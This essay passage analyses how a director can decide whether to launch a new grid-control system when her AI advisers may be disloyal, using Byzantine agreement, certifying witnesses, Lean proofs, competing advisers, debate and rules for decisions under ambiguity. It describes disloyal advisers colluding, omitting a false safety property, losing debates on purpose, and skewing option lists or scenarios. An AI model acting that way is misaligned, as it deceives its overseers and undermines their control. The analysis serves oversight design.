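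Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant is lying, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three orders and make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. Asking only for rough agreement, such as attacks within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower that number.

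Signed messages let the loyal generals agree however many traitors there are, provided nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. Each lieutenant can show the other exactly what he received from the commander. Two conflicting orders with the commander's signature prove that he is a traitor, and the lieutenants can then follow a rule they agreed on earlier, such as retreating. The proof holds even if the traitors collude and forge each other's signatures. However, anyone can reuse a genuine signed message, so each one needs a serial number. Otherwise somebody could take an approval that the board signed for last month's trial and present it tonight.

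Signatures show who sent a message, but not whether it is true. If a faulty radar reports a missile that isn't there, the generals' method can at most make every computer use the same false report. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers.

### When one person reads every report

The generals need a two-thirds majority because they must agree by passing messages to each other. The director is one person and can have every adviser report directly to her. Suppose she knows that at most m advisers are disloyal and that the loyal ones are always right. If m + 1 advisers recommend launching, at least one of them is loyal, so launching is right. For the loyal advisers to supply m + 1 recommendations on their own, a simple majority must be loyal, so she needs 2m + 1 advisers in total, or three if one may be disloyal.

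The generals' problem returns when several parties have to act together. Suppose two regional control centres had to switch to the new system at the same moment, on orders from headquarters. If one of the three parties were disloyal, it could cause one centre to switch and the other not to, unless headquarters signed its orders.

The director doesn't actually know how many of her advisers are disloyal. Suppose she has three, each loyal with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and that the disloyal ones always report the reverse of the truth. The majority is then right with probability 0.972, and following it is worth

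0.8 × 0.972 − 19.8 × 0.028 = 0.22,

although following any one of the three would be worth −1.26. With five advisers, following the majority is worth 0.62.

At the director's stakes, requiring four recommendations out of five instead of a bare majority raises the value of the vote from 0.62 to 0.73. Lamport and colleagues observe that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argue that neither decision could then be called bad. That is reasonable if attacking and retreating carry similar risks. But the director's launch could lose 99 and gain only 1, so launching would be a very bad decision if her loyal advisers were evenly divided.

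Copies of one model don't count as several advisers. They tend to make the same mistakes, and if training made one copy disloyal, it made them all disloyal. Lamport and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that larger armies also need more than two-thirds of their generals to be loyal. They imagine each of three generals playing the parts of several others, so that one traitor accounts for several disloyal votes. If four of an agency's seven advisers are built on one company's model, a single disloyal company could make most of the advisers disloyal.

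Consulting more separate advisers can't protect the director from somebody who controls them all. Even if the vote were otherwise perfect, she would have to be at least 96.1 per cent sure that nobody controls the whole group, the same trust threshold she started with for a single adviser. She may find it easier to be that sure about ten unrelated organisations than about one, but counting their votes can't make her that sure.

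### Answers that carry their own proof

The director wouldn't need to count votes if she could verify the answer herself. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return every answer with a witness, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. A short separate program, called a checker, usually does the checking.

Suppose the agency wants to service all its substations over two nights without switching off two directly connected substations on the same night. An adviser analyses the network of several thousand substations and reports whether this is possible. If it is, the witness is the schedule, and the checker confirms that every power line joins a substation serviced on the first night to one serviced on the second.

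If no schedule exists, the witness is a loop with an odd number of substations. Say lines run from A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E and E back to A. If A is on Monday, B has to be on Tuesday, C on Monday, D on Tuesday and E on Monday. But E is connected to A, which is also on Monday. Starting with A on Tuesday leads to the same clash. These five lines prove that no schedule exists for the whole network, and the director only has to confirm that they are on the map. She doesn't need to know how the adviser found the loop, or that every network without a schedule contains one.

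McConnell and colleagues were mainly concerned with bugs, but a witness protects just as well against lies. A disloyal adviser can refuse to provide one, but it can't provide a valid one for a false answer, and neither can a hundred disloyal advisers working together. The director can therefore rely on a valid witness even from an adviser she knows to be disloyal. If she consults a hundred advisers and only one is loyal, she can still get the right answer, as long as that one can find a witness.

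Colluding advisers would have to attack something else, such as the checker or the data. Checkers are usually short enough for the agency's own engineers to write and inspect. The data are harder to protect. Suppose the adviser searches a sorted list of recalled parts for serial number 57 and reports that it isn't there, giving the neighbouring entries 52 and 61 as its witness. The witness proves that 57 is absent if the list is in order. But if somebody has moved 57 to the end, the same witness passes the check and the agency installs a recalled part. Checking the order of the list means reading all of it, which the search was supposed to avoid.

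### What a proof checker leaves open

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Mathematicians have no particular reason to trust the model's reasoning. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

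Readers have to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification. Someone who completely distrusts the model can still rely on a proof that Lean accepts, but has to work through an ordinary manuscript line by line.

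Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose the adviser gives the director a Lean proof that no line will overload while demand stays below capacity. If the file's definition of "line" leaves out transformers, the proof is valid but a transformer could still burn out. If the file defines capacity as zero, demand is never below capacity, and the theorem is true of any grid, however dangerous. A person who understands both Lean and the grid has to read the definitions, and the adviser shouldn't choose that person.

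The question of who writes the formal statement came up in August, with an earlier release of ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten Lean proofs had no steps left unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI credits the mathematical arguments to the model but takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, which its staff helped to prepare. The equivalent for the director would be to have the agency's engineers write down what has to be true of the grid and have the adviser supply only the proof.

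The agency's engineers should also decide which properties need proving. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but its failures don't weaken the proofs that succeeded. A safety case is different because one missing property can matter more than all the rest. A disloyal adviser could supply flawless proofs of nine safety properties and never mention a tenth that is false. The director can guard against this by listing the required properties herself and holding the launch if any proof is missing.

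### Which parts of a launch decision can have a proof

No proof can settle whether launching is right, because that depends on next winter's demand, what attackers try and how much the board minds a blackout. Proof also can't settle every question about software alone. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a program that runs any program it is given, on the promise that the given program will eventually stop, and reports the result. A certifying version would have to prove, for every input, either that the result is correct or that the promise is false. Such a version could be used to solve the halting problem, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

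Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with proofs in mind. McConnell and colleagues show that a formal proof of a program's correctness can form part of the witness for each of its answers. The grid system's designers could therefore have kept the part that controls the switches small and simple enough to prove correct.

Many questions about the physical network also have good witnesses. The director might ask whether the grid would stay connected if any two substations failed. If it wouldn't, the witness is the names of two substations whose loss would split it. If it would, the witness is a longer, ordered list of lines. Removing each line in turn and merging the substations at its two ends leaves four substations, each joined to the other three. The checker confirms that both substations had at least three neighbours just before each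 merge.

Partial proofs can make a large difference to the decision. The director thinks that launching is wrong with probability 0.2. Suppose that 0.15 of this comes from faults that the proofs would rule out, and that a loyal adviser can always supply the proofs when launching is right. If she launches only when the proofs pass and the adviser recommends it, the rule is worth at least

0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 99 = 0.72 − 0.495 = 0.225,

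compared with −1.26 for following the adviser without proofs. The trust threshold falls from 0.961 to 0.861. The calculation already assumes that a disloyal adviser recommends launching in every bad case that the proofs don't cover. Those cases probably include the one where the controller itself is disloyal, since nobody has a formal definition of loyalty to give to Lean.

### Advisers with opposing interests

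Rivalry between advisers might help with the questions that proofs can't settle. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's aims include the patient's recovery, but also getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. No system's aims match the doctor's exactly, but their preferences for particular drugs can cancel out, so that the average of their aims matches the doctor's.

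Collina and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let u(x, y) be the user's payoff from action x when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(x, y) be the payoff of adviser i. There have to be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant k such that

| Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(x, y) + k − u(x, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some mix of the advisers' aims has to match the user's aims with an error of at most ε. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

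The director might consult two advisers that both know whether launching is right. Both advisers' owners care about the grid as much as she does, but the first owner also earns a fee of 2 from any launch, while the second runs the old system and would lose 10. Five parts of the first owner's aims plus one part of the second's give the director's aims, because the fee and the loss cancel. If both advisers kept quiet, she would hold, and everybody would get zero. If the first adviser told her the truth, she would launch in the 80% of cases where launching was right, and its owner would expect 0.8 × (1 + 2) = 2.4. The first adviser therefore has a reason to tell the truth, and the second can't prevent it from doing so.

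The general proof extends this reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can do better by changing its behaviour while the others keep to theirs, so none can gain by switching to the behaviour of a perfectly loyal adviser. If the user would get the same result whichever adviser switched, then no adviser prefers that result to the current one, and it can't be better by the weighted mix of their aims either. Since that mix is nearly the same as the user's aims, she must already be doing nearly as well as she would with a loyal adviser.

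Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this:

- If a loyal adviser could tell the user enough to find her best action, she loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium, compared with having that adviser.
- If a loyal adviser could only help her estimate the value of each action, she can still do nearly as well. But she has to report her own estimates honestly and choose by a rule that usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. The guarantee weakens with the errors in her estimates and the randomness of her choice.
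- If she evaluates all the advisers beforehand and then deals only with the best one, the limit of 2ε holds whatever information the advisers have. An agency that awards one contract after a trial period is in roughly this position.

These guarantees are weak at the director's stakes. Collina and colleagues measure payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, while the director's run from −99 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 equals 1 on her scale. The guarantee would then allow her to lose 2, which is more than the 0.8 that perfect advice is worth. It is informative only if the mix matches her aims with an error of less than 0.4 per cent of the whole scale. The rule that sometimes picks the worse-looking action is also unattractive, because one mistaken launch loses 99.

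The paper's experiments suggest that good mixes are fairly easy to find, but not that they are as good as the theorems require. Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect imitations. The best mix of the imitations had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single one. In a similar test with film ratings by real viewers, the best mix reduced the error by about 75 per cent, while a plain average did worse than the best single imitation. These figures average the error over many cases, but the theorems depend on the largest gap in any relevant case. A mix could match the director's views on ordinary days and still be badly wrong about a grid collapse.

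Collina and colleagues also simulated the contest in which the user picks one adviser, with up to six advisers and nine actions. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases adding a second adviser improved the result significantly.

A more basic difficulty is that the user in this model knows how each adviser will respond in every situation. Collina and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it, so users can learn how it behaves. That is fair for an adviser with a steady bias. But a disloyal adviser that is waiting for the launch also has fixed weights, and the director can't learn from its past behavior what it will do that night. Rivalry therefore helps much more when the advisers' owners openly want different things than when an adviser conceals what it will do.

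Collusion is a problem even when the director knows how her advisers behave. The second owner expects 0.8 × (1 − 10) = −7.2 if the truth comes out, so he could pay the first owner 5 to keep quiet. Both would be better off, and the director would hold, losing the 0.8 that the truth was worth to her. The aims still match hers perfectly, but a Nash equilibrium rules out only changes that one adviser would make alone, not deals between advisers. If both owners secretly wanted the grid to fail, the condition would be false, because an aim that all the advisers share doesn't cancel out in any mix of their aims.

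### Debate before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more direct rivalry, in which two AI systems, each of whose only goal is to win, argue about a claim and a person picks the winner. As Collina and colleagues describe it, the hope is that honesty will be the best strategy, because it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one successfully.

Suppose one system argues for launching based on a simulation with 10,000 steps. The director can't check them all. But an opposing system has to find only one bad step, perhaps one where a transformer carries twice its rated load, and the director can check that step herself. If the first system replies that the rating is out of date, its opponent can direct her to the plate on the transformer. Each exchange narrows the dispute until it reaches something she can settle.

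This works only if the honest system can find the bad step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras studied which problems let an honest debater with limited computing power win when the judge can consult human judgement only a limited number of times. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into so many tangled parts that its opponent can't tell which one is false.

The judge doesn't have to know which debater is loyal, but she has to be right very often. Given the director's stakes, a verdict to launch is enough on its own only if judges are right more than 96.1 per cent of the time, both when launching is right and when it is wrong. If judges in an experiment reached the truth in 90 per cent of debates, that would be impressive, but the director would still want the outside laboratory's report.

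Debate is particularly vulnerable to collusion because a system can lose on purpose. A disloyal system that wants a wrong launch will argue badly for holding. Collina and colleagues distinguish their model from debate because their advisers care about what the user does, while debaters are supposed to care only about winning. If judges were right in 98 per cent of honest debates, following their verdicts would be worth 0.39, but a 2 per cent chance that both debaters wanted a wrong launch would be enough to make that value negative.

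The director can reduce this danger by opening the debate to more challengers and accepting only objections that she can check, since she would then need just one challenger to be both loyal and competent. Suppose that each challenger has an even chance of finding and reporting the flaw in a bad launch, independently of the others. Five challengers would all fail to report it only one time in 32. Launching when none of them produced a valid objection would be worth 0.8 − 19.8/32 = 0.18. But this depends on the challengers failing independently. If there were even a 1 per cent chance that somebody had silenced all five, she should hold.

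## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

Many of the calculations so far have used 0.9 for *a*, the probability that the adviser is loyal, but nobody at the agency could defend that number. Suppose the security team found signs of a break-in at the adviser's supplier last year and won't go above 0.6. The auditors, who found nothing wrong with the adviser itself, say 0.97. The director has no good reason to prefer either estimate or any number in between, so she can say only that *a* lies somewhere from 0.6 to 0.97.

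Following the adviser alone is then worth anything from −7.44 to 0.18. She could pick a number anyway, or use a rule that works with the whole range.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

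No probability can explain both preferences. If you think the chance of drawing a red ball from the unknown urn is less than one half, you must think the chance of drawing a black one is more than one half, so you should want to bet on black there. Ellsberg gathered his evidence by asking people informally. Later experimenters have often found the same pattern, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people usually assume.

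The pattern breaks a rule that many theorists regard as part of being rational. Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they had a probability for everything. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any result that is the same whichever option they choose. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix, many people would rather bet on red than on blue. When yellow is added as a winning color to both bets, many switch and prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 marbles are blue or yellow. But in each choice, drawing yellow gives the same result for both bets, so under Savage's principle nobody should switch.

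According to Ellsberg, Howard Raiffa responded that people who choose this way need more practice with the axioms. Ellsberg himself thought the choices were deliberate and orderly. People act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, even though they don't expect it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give a different explanation for why people avoid bets with unknown odds. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't, so people avoid bets that someone could have rigged. This caution is a mistake when the experimenter is honest, but the director has good reason for it, because someone may have tampered with her adviser.

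### Four plans on one table

Theorists who take Ellsberg's choices seriously often represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. A common way to picture the set is as a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities. The director's committee has a member for every value of *a* from 0.6 to 0.97.

Suppose she has four plans to choose from. She can hold, follow the adviser alone, launch only if the adviser and one outside laboratory both recommend it, or launch only if two outside laboratories do. Each laboratory is right nine times in ten, independently of everything else, and the delay does no harm. As before, a disloyal adviser reports the opposite of the truth.

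| Plan | Value if a = 0.6 | Value if a = 0.9 | Value if a = 0.97 | Largest regret | Share of the range where it is worth at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Adviser alone | −7.44 | −1.26 | 0.18 | 7.89 | 0% |
| Adviser and one laboratory | −0.36 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Two laboratories | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 100% |

Each rule uses different columns.

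### A single best guess

A strict Bayesian would tell the director to choose a probability, however shaky, and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) report in *Tough enough?*, a paper on decisions under deep uncertainty, that John Broome gives similar advice about climate policy. This approach obeys Savage's axioms and always gives an answer. If the director's best guess is 0.9, the last two plans tie at 0.45. She should use the two laboratories if her guess is lower, and the adviser and one laboratory if it is higher.

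Her choice would then depend on a digit she made up. This does little harm near the tie, since at 0.91 the better plan is ahead by only 0.03. A confident guess is more dangerous. If she settled on 0.97 and had no laboratory to ask, she would follow the adviser alone for an expected gain of 0.18. If the security team's 0.6 was the better estimate, that plan was worth −7.44. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, people look for other rules mainly because they worry that a policy that is best on one's own guess may be disastrous on other probabilities consistent with the evidence.

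A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has tossed. A Bayesian may give heads a probability of one half in both cases. Bayesians reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, because one more toss barely changes the probability for the first coin but can change it for the second.

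This reply has some practical value for the director. Suppose her 0.9 is an average. She thinks there is an 81 per cent chance that the supplier was never breached, in which case *a* is 0.97, and a 19 per cent chance that it was, in which case *a* is 0.6. If she has only the adviser to go on, investigating the supplier to find out which is true would be worth 0.81 × 0.18, or about 0.15, since she would follow the adviser only if there had been no breach. If her 0.9 already took account of everything anyone could find out about the supplier, the investigation would be worth nothing.

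It also matters who supplied an exact number. If the director puts the probability that launching is right at 0.8 based on simulations the adviser ran, using that number in a formula doesn't make it more trustworthy. A range is no better if the adviser supplied its ends.

### Maximin: judge each plan by its worst value

The best-known rule for a set of probabilities comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989. The value of a plan f is

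min E_P[u(f)], taken over every probability P in a set C.

One scores each plan by its lowest expected value across the probabilities in the set, then chooses the plan with the highest score. This fits the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's choices. A bet on that urn wins with probability one half. If the person's set includes probabilities below one half for each colour in the unknown urn, both bets on the unknown urn score lower.

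Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions acts as if they followed this rule. To allow for hedging, two of the conditions replace the usual axiom that mixing two options with the same third one never changes which is better. One keeps the axiom only when the third option has a certain result, and so can't hedge anything. The other, "uncertainty aversion", is that if you are indifferent between two bets, you never like a mixture of them less than either one. For example, suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains.

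In this theorem the set C comes from the person's choices, so a cautious person may have a wider set than a bolder one with the same evidence. The director instead applies the rule to a range that her experts supplied. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow this reading, and connect it to a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for problems where nobody knows the probabilities.

Under maximin, the director should hold if her only other option is to follow the adviser alone, because the lowest value is 0 for holding and −7.44 for following the adviser. If all four plans are available, she should use the two laboratories, whose lowest value, 0.45, is the highest of the four.

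Maximin's main drawback is that one pessimist can outweigh everyone else. Suppose the director has only one laboratory, and 19 of her 20 experts put *a* at 0.97 while one puts it at 0.6. Launching when the adviser and the laboratory agree is worth 0.64 on 19 of the estimates and −0.36 on the other. The average is 0.59, but under maximin she would hold. She would also hold if 999 of 1,000 experts said 0.97 and one said 0.6.

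### Hurwicz: give the best case some weight

Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each plan by a mix of its best and worst values:

w × best + (1 − w) × worst,

where w is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses the person's optimism. Fudenberg and Liang follow this approach with the hospital that might delegate treatment decisions. When w is zero, the rule is the same as maximin.

The director would have to be very optimistic to rely on the adviser. She would need to put more than 97.6 per cent of the weight on the best case to prefer following it alone to holding. With all four plans available, she would replace one of the two laboratories with the adviser only if w was above 0.81. She may find it easier to say that her w is below 0.81 than to give an exact value for *a*. But w expresses only her attitude, so evidence about the adviser can't show that her w is wrong.

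Mogensen and Thorstad object that this rule, like maximin, ignores everything between the extremes. They imagine two climate taxes that do about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if markets fail severely, but one does much better if markets fail moderately. That tax seems preferable, but Hurwicz's rule could choose the other because of a tiny advantage at the extremes. This problem can't arise in the director's table, because each plan's value changes in a straight line as *a* rises, so the values at the extremes determine those in between. It could arise if she were comparing grid designs, because one might cope much better than another with moderately heavy demand.

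### Minimax regret: avoid the biggest missed opportunity

Savage suggested choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what a plan is worth and what the best available plan would have been worth in the same circumstances. If the director can only hold or follow the adviser alone, holding has a maximum regret of 0.18, because following would have been worth that much if *a* were 0.97. Following has a maximum regret of 7.44, so she should hold.

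Minimax regret is less one-sided than maximin because it also counts missed gains. Suppose the only alternative to holding is to launch when the adviser and one laboratory agree. Under maximin, holding is the better choice because the launch plan might be worth −0.36. But holding could mean missing a gain of 0.64, which is larger than that possible loss, so the launch plan is better under minimax regret.

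A plan's maximum regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Adding the two-laboratory plan raises the maximum regret of using the adviser and one laboratory from 0.36 to 0.81, while that of holding stays at 0.64. Holding now ranks above using the adviser and one laboratory, although neither plan has changed. In other cases, adding a plan can change which of the original plans is chosen. An adviser that helps draw up the list could use this to influence the choice, even if everything it reported about each option was true.

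### Robust satisficing: do well enough almost everywhere

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND work on policy problems with too many unknowns to reduce to one range. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. In a climate policy study that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared taxes, subsidies for new energy technology, and a combination of both. They built a computer model, chose 1,611 plausible combinations of its unknown quantities, and looked for policies with low regret across the resulting scenarios. The combination could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and the technology improved enough through use or large-scale production. The method's last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to revise the policy or the scenarios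 if necessary.

A choice rule called robust satisficing often accompanies this method. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. If the director counts 0.2 as good enough, the two-laboratory plan meets that standard across the whole range of *a*, and the adviser with one laboratory meets it across 44 per cent of the range.

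Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should want a result that is good enough instead of the best one. A natural alternative is to choose the plan that is best over the largest part of the range. They compare this to an election in which each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing to one in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Naming one favourite can split the vote. In the director's case, the two-laboratory plan is best over 81 per cent of the range, and the adviser with one laboratory over 19 per cent. But if the two-laboratory plan came in five slightly different versions, each best over a fifth of that 81 per cent, each would get about 16 per cent and the plan using the adviser would win. Approval voting avoids this because a voter who approves of one version will usually approve of them all.

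The argument works only if "good enough" has a fixed meaning. Lempert and his colleagues usually define it as low regret, which makes the answer depend on the list again. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially where catastrophe is possible. They argue that an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

Choosing the standard is also difficult. At a standard of zero, holding and the two-laboratory plan both pass everywhere, so the director needs another reason to choose between them. Here she can choose the two-laboratory plan because it is better at every value of *a*. At a standard of 0.5, the two-laboratory plan never passes, and the adviser with one laboratory is chosen even though it meets the standard over only 14 per cent of the range. A standard set slightly too high therefore leads her to choose the less dependable plan.

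A deeper problem is that "most of the range" may bring probabilities back in. The 44 per cent in the table treats equal steps in *a* as equally important. If the director measured the same range in odds, from 1.5 to 1 up to about 32 to 1, the adviser with one laboratory would pass across 91 per cent of it, though nothing about the adviser had changed. The director has no evidence that either scale is right. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over an unknown quantity has the same difficulty.

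Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer, though they aren't sure how persuasive it is. If no single probability is correct, the members of the committee aren't rival guesses at the truth, so one can measure how many approve of a plan without assigning each a probability of being right. The answer fails when the list consists of possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

Mogensen and Thorstad also doubt that experience can settle whether the rule works for long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen the long-term results.

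### What the two-laboratory plan does not protect against

The two-laboratory plan wins under most of these rules because it doesn't use the adviser, so its value of 0.45 doesn't depend on *a*. It does depend on p, the probability that launching is right, which so far has been 0.8. For other values of p the plan is worth

0.81 × p − 0.99 × (1 − p) = 1.8p − 0.99,

which is below zero when p is below 0.55.

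If the director thinks p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, the plan is worth between −0.09 and 0.45. She should now hold under maximin but still use the laboratories under minimax regret, because her maximum regret is 0.45 if she holds and only 0.09 if she uses them. If she added a third laboratory and launched only when all three recommended it, both rules would favour that plan over holding, because it is worth more than holding whenever p is above 0.12.

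A third laboratory helps much less if an enemy can control all of them. If an enemy made both laboratories in the two-laboratory plan report the reverse of the truth, the plan would be worth −19.8. A 2.2 per cent chance of this is enough to make the plan worse than holding. With three laboratories, that threshold rises only to 2.8 per cent.

### When listening makes an opinion vaguer

Using sets of probabilities has the strange consequence that advice can widen the director's range of probabilities whichever option it favors. Philosophers call this dilation. Suppose the agency gets a new adviser about which she knows nothing, so *a* could be anything from 0 to 1. Before it reports, she thinks that launching is right with probability 0.8. It then recommends launching. If *a* is close to 1, launching is almost certainly right, and if *a* is close to 0, launching is almost certainly wrong, so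 her probability that launching is right now ranges from 0 to 1. The range would have been just as wide if the adviser had recommended holding.

Roger White made the problem well known among philosophers with a coin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on the heads side of a fair coin if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, with its denial on the other side. Paint hides which side is which. The coin lands with the claim facing up. You began with a probability of one half for heads, but now that probability could be anything, because you don't know whether the claim is true. White found this absurd, since a claim you know nothing about shouldn't affect your opinion of a fair coin. He also argued that if you know you will have no definite opinion whichever side lands up, you shouldn't have one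 now.

Dilation can explain how Good's theorem fails for someone without precise probabilities. Suppose a wrong launch would lose only 3, so that launching without advice is worth 0.2. After hearing from the new adviser, she can't rule out that launching is certainly wrong, so the worst expected value of launching is −3. If she follows maximin, she then holds, whatever the adviser recommended. She ends up with 0 instead of 0.2, so she would have done better not to listen.

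Defenders of imprecise probabilities have several replies. The recommendation is relevant, because it would leave her opinion unchanged only if *a* were exactly one half. For every other value it is evidence for or against launching, and she doesn't know which. Each committee member updates in the normal way, and their differing conclusions reflect a real disagreement about the adviser. The two possible recommendations also have different effects, since a member who becomes confident in launching after one becomes doubtful after the other. White treats these results as the same when complaining of "no definite opinion whichever side lands up".

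In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern add that people can lose opinions in a similar way under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't just a by-product of using sets of probabilities. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether updating differently, or limiting which sets count as reasonable, could avoid dilation.

These replies make the director's vague opinion easier to accept, but she still loses the 0.2 because she judges the launch again after the advice arrives. The plan "launch regardless of the advice" is worth 0.2 at every value of *a*, and she would have chosen it under maximin if she had compared whole plans beforehand.

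Another problem with complete ignorance is that ordinary evidence can't reduce it. If *a* could be anything from 0 to 1, that range stays the same after the adviser passes a test, because a committee member who is certain of disloyalty stays certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of assuming nothing, while Susanna Rinard argued that nobody's opinion ever really spans the full range. The director can learn from a test if she rules out the extremes. If she starts with a range of 0.6 to 0.97, a pass on a test that catches 80 per cent of disloyal advisers moves it to about 0.88 to 0.99. The test would have to catch 94 per cent for the whole range to clear the trust threshold of 0.961.

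### Paralysis, and the worst case of holding

A rule that ranks plans by their worst possible outcome would stop anyone from doing anything, as critics often complain about worst-case rules. Any plan that might launch could lose 99, so the director would have to hold even if a hundred laboratories recommended launching. Maximin expected utility is less strict because it ranks plans by their worst *expected* value, and the two-laboratory plan passes easily.

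Other rules may leave the director without an answer. One permits any plan unless another is better at every value of *a*. It eliminates holding and following the adviser alone, since the two-laboratory plan is always better, but it can't choose between the two plans that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this kind of gap on the grounds that a theory should be able to represent cases where the evidence doesn't show which option is better. That may accurately describe her evidence, but she still has to choose tonight.

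Judging decisions one at a time can also lead to refusing a sure gain. Adam Elga gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who uses maximin with a wide enough range of probabilities rejects each bet on its own, although the two together are certain to win 5. Elga first argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. An agency could make the same mistake by rejecting two projects separately when the risks of one offset those of the other.

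Worst-case rules don't always favour holding. The commander in the earlier example, who may be under missile attack, would lose 99 by holding if the attack were real or by launching if it weren't. Suppose the probability of a real attack is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The worst expected value of launching is −69, when the probability is 0.3, and the worst for holding is −79.2, when it is 0.8. Under maximin, the commander should launch. If the range stopped at 0.6, the worst for holding would be −59.4, and the commander should hold. The choice therefore depends on whether the commander considers scenarios that put the probability above 0.6. A disloyal adviser who supplies the scenarios can change the decision by adding an alarming one or leaving one out, without recommending anything.

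### Tiny probabilities of vast loss

The director may also hear about disasters that are very unlikely but far worse than a wrong launch. Suppose each launch also had a one in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000, perhaps by destroying equipment across the continent. That adds an expected loss of 2 per launch. Under the two-laboratory plan she launches about 65 per cent of the time, so the plan's added expected loss is 0.65 × 2 = 1.3. This is more than the 0.45 the plan is worth, so by expected value she should hold.

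If everyone ignored risks of one in 10,000 because they almost certainly won't happen this time, disasters would be common. If a thousand agencies each took an independent one in a thousand risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Decision-makers should give a small probability its full weight when people independent of the adviser can explain how the disaster would happen and roughly how likely it is. Those people also have to compare it with the risks of holding, since an old grid can fail disastrously too.

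Robust satisficing can miss such a disaster because, under this rule, a plan's score is the share of the range where the plan is good enough. A plan that narrowly fails in one part of the range gets the same score as a plan that loses everything there. A director who uses the rule should therefore also check how bad the failures are.

A disloyal adviser can hide a risk by reporting a very small probability. Suppose an adviser that is loyal with probability 0.9 reports that the chance of an irreparable collapse is one in a million. The figure is right if the adviser is loyal, but the real chance might be one in a hundred if it is not. The director's estimate should then be about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from her doubt about the adviser. The adviser's reassurances cannot lower her estimate much, however precise they are.

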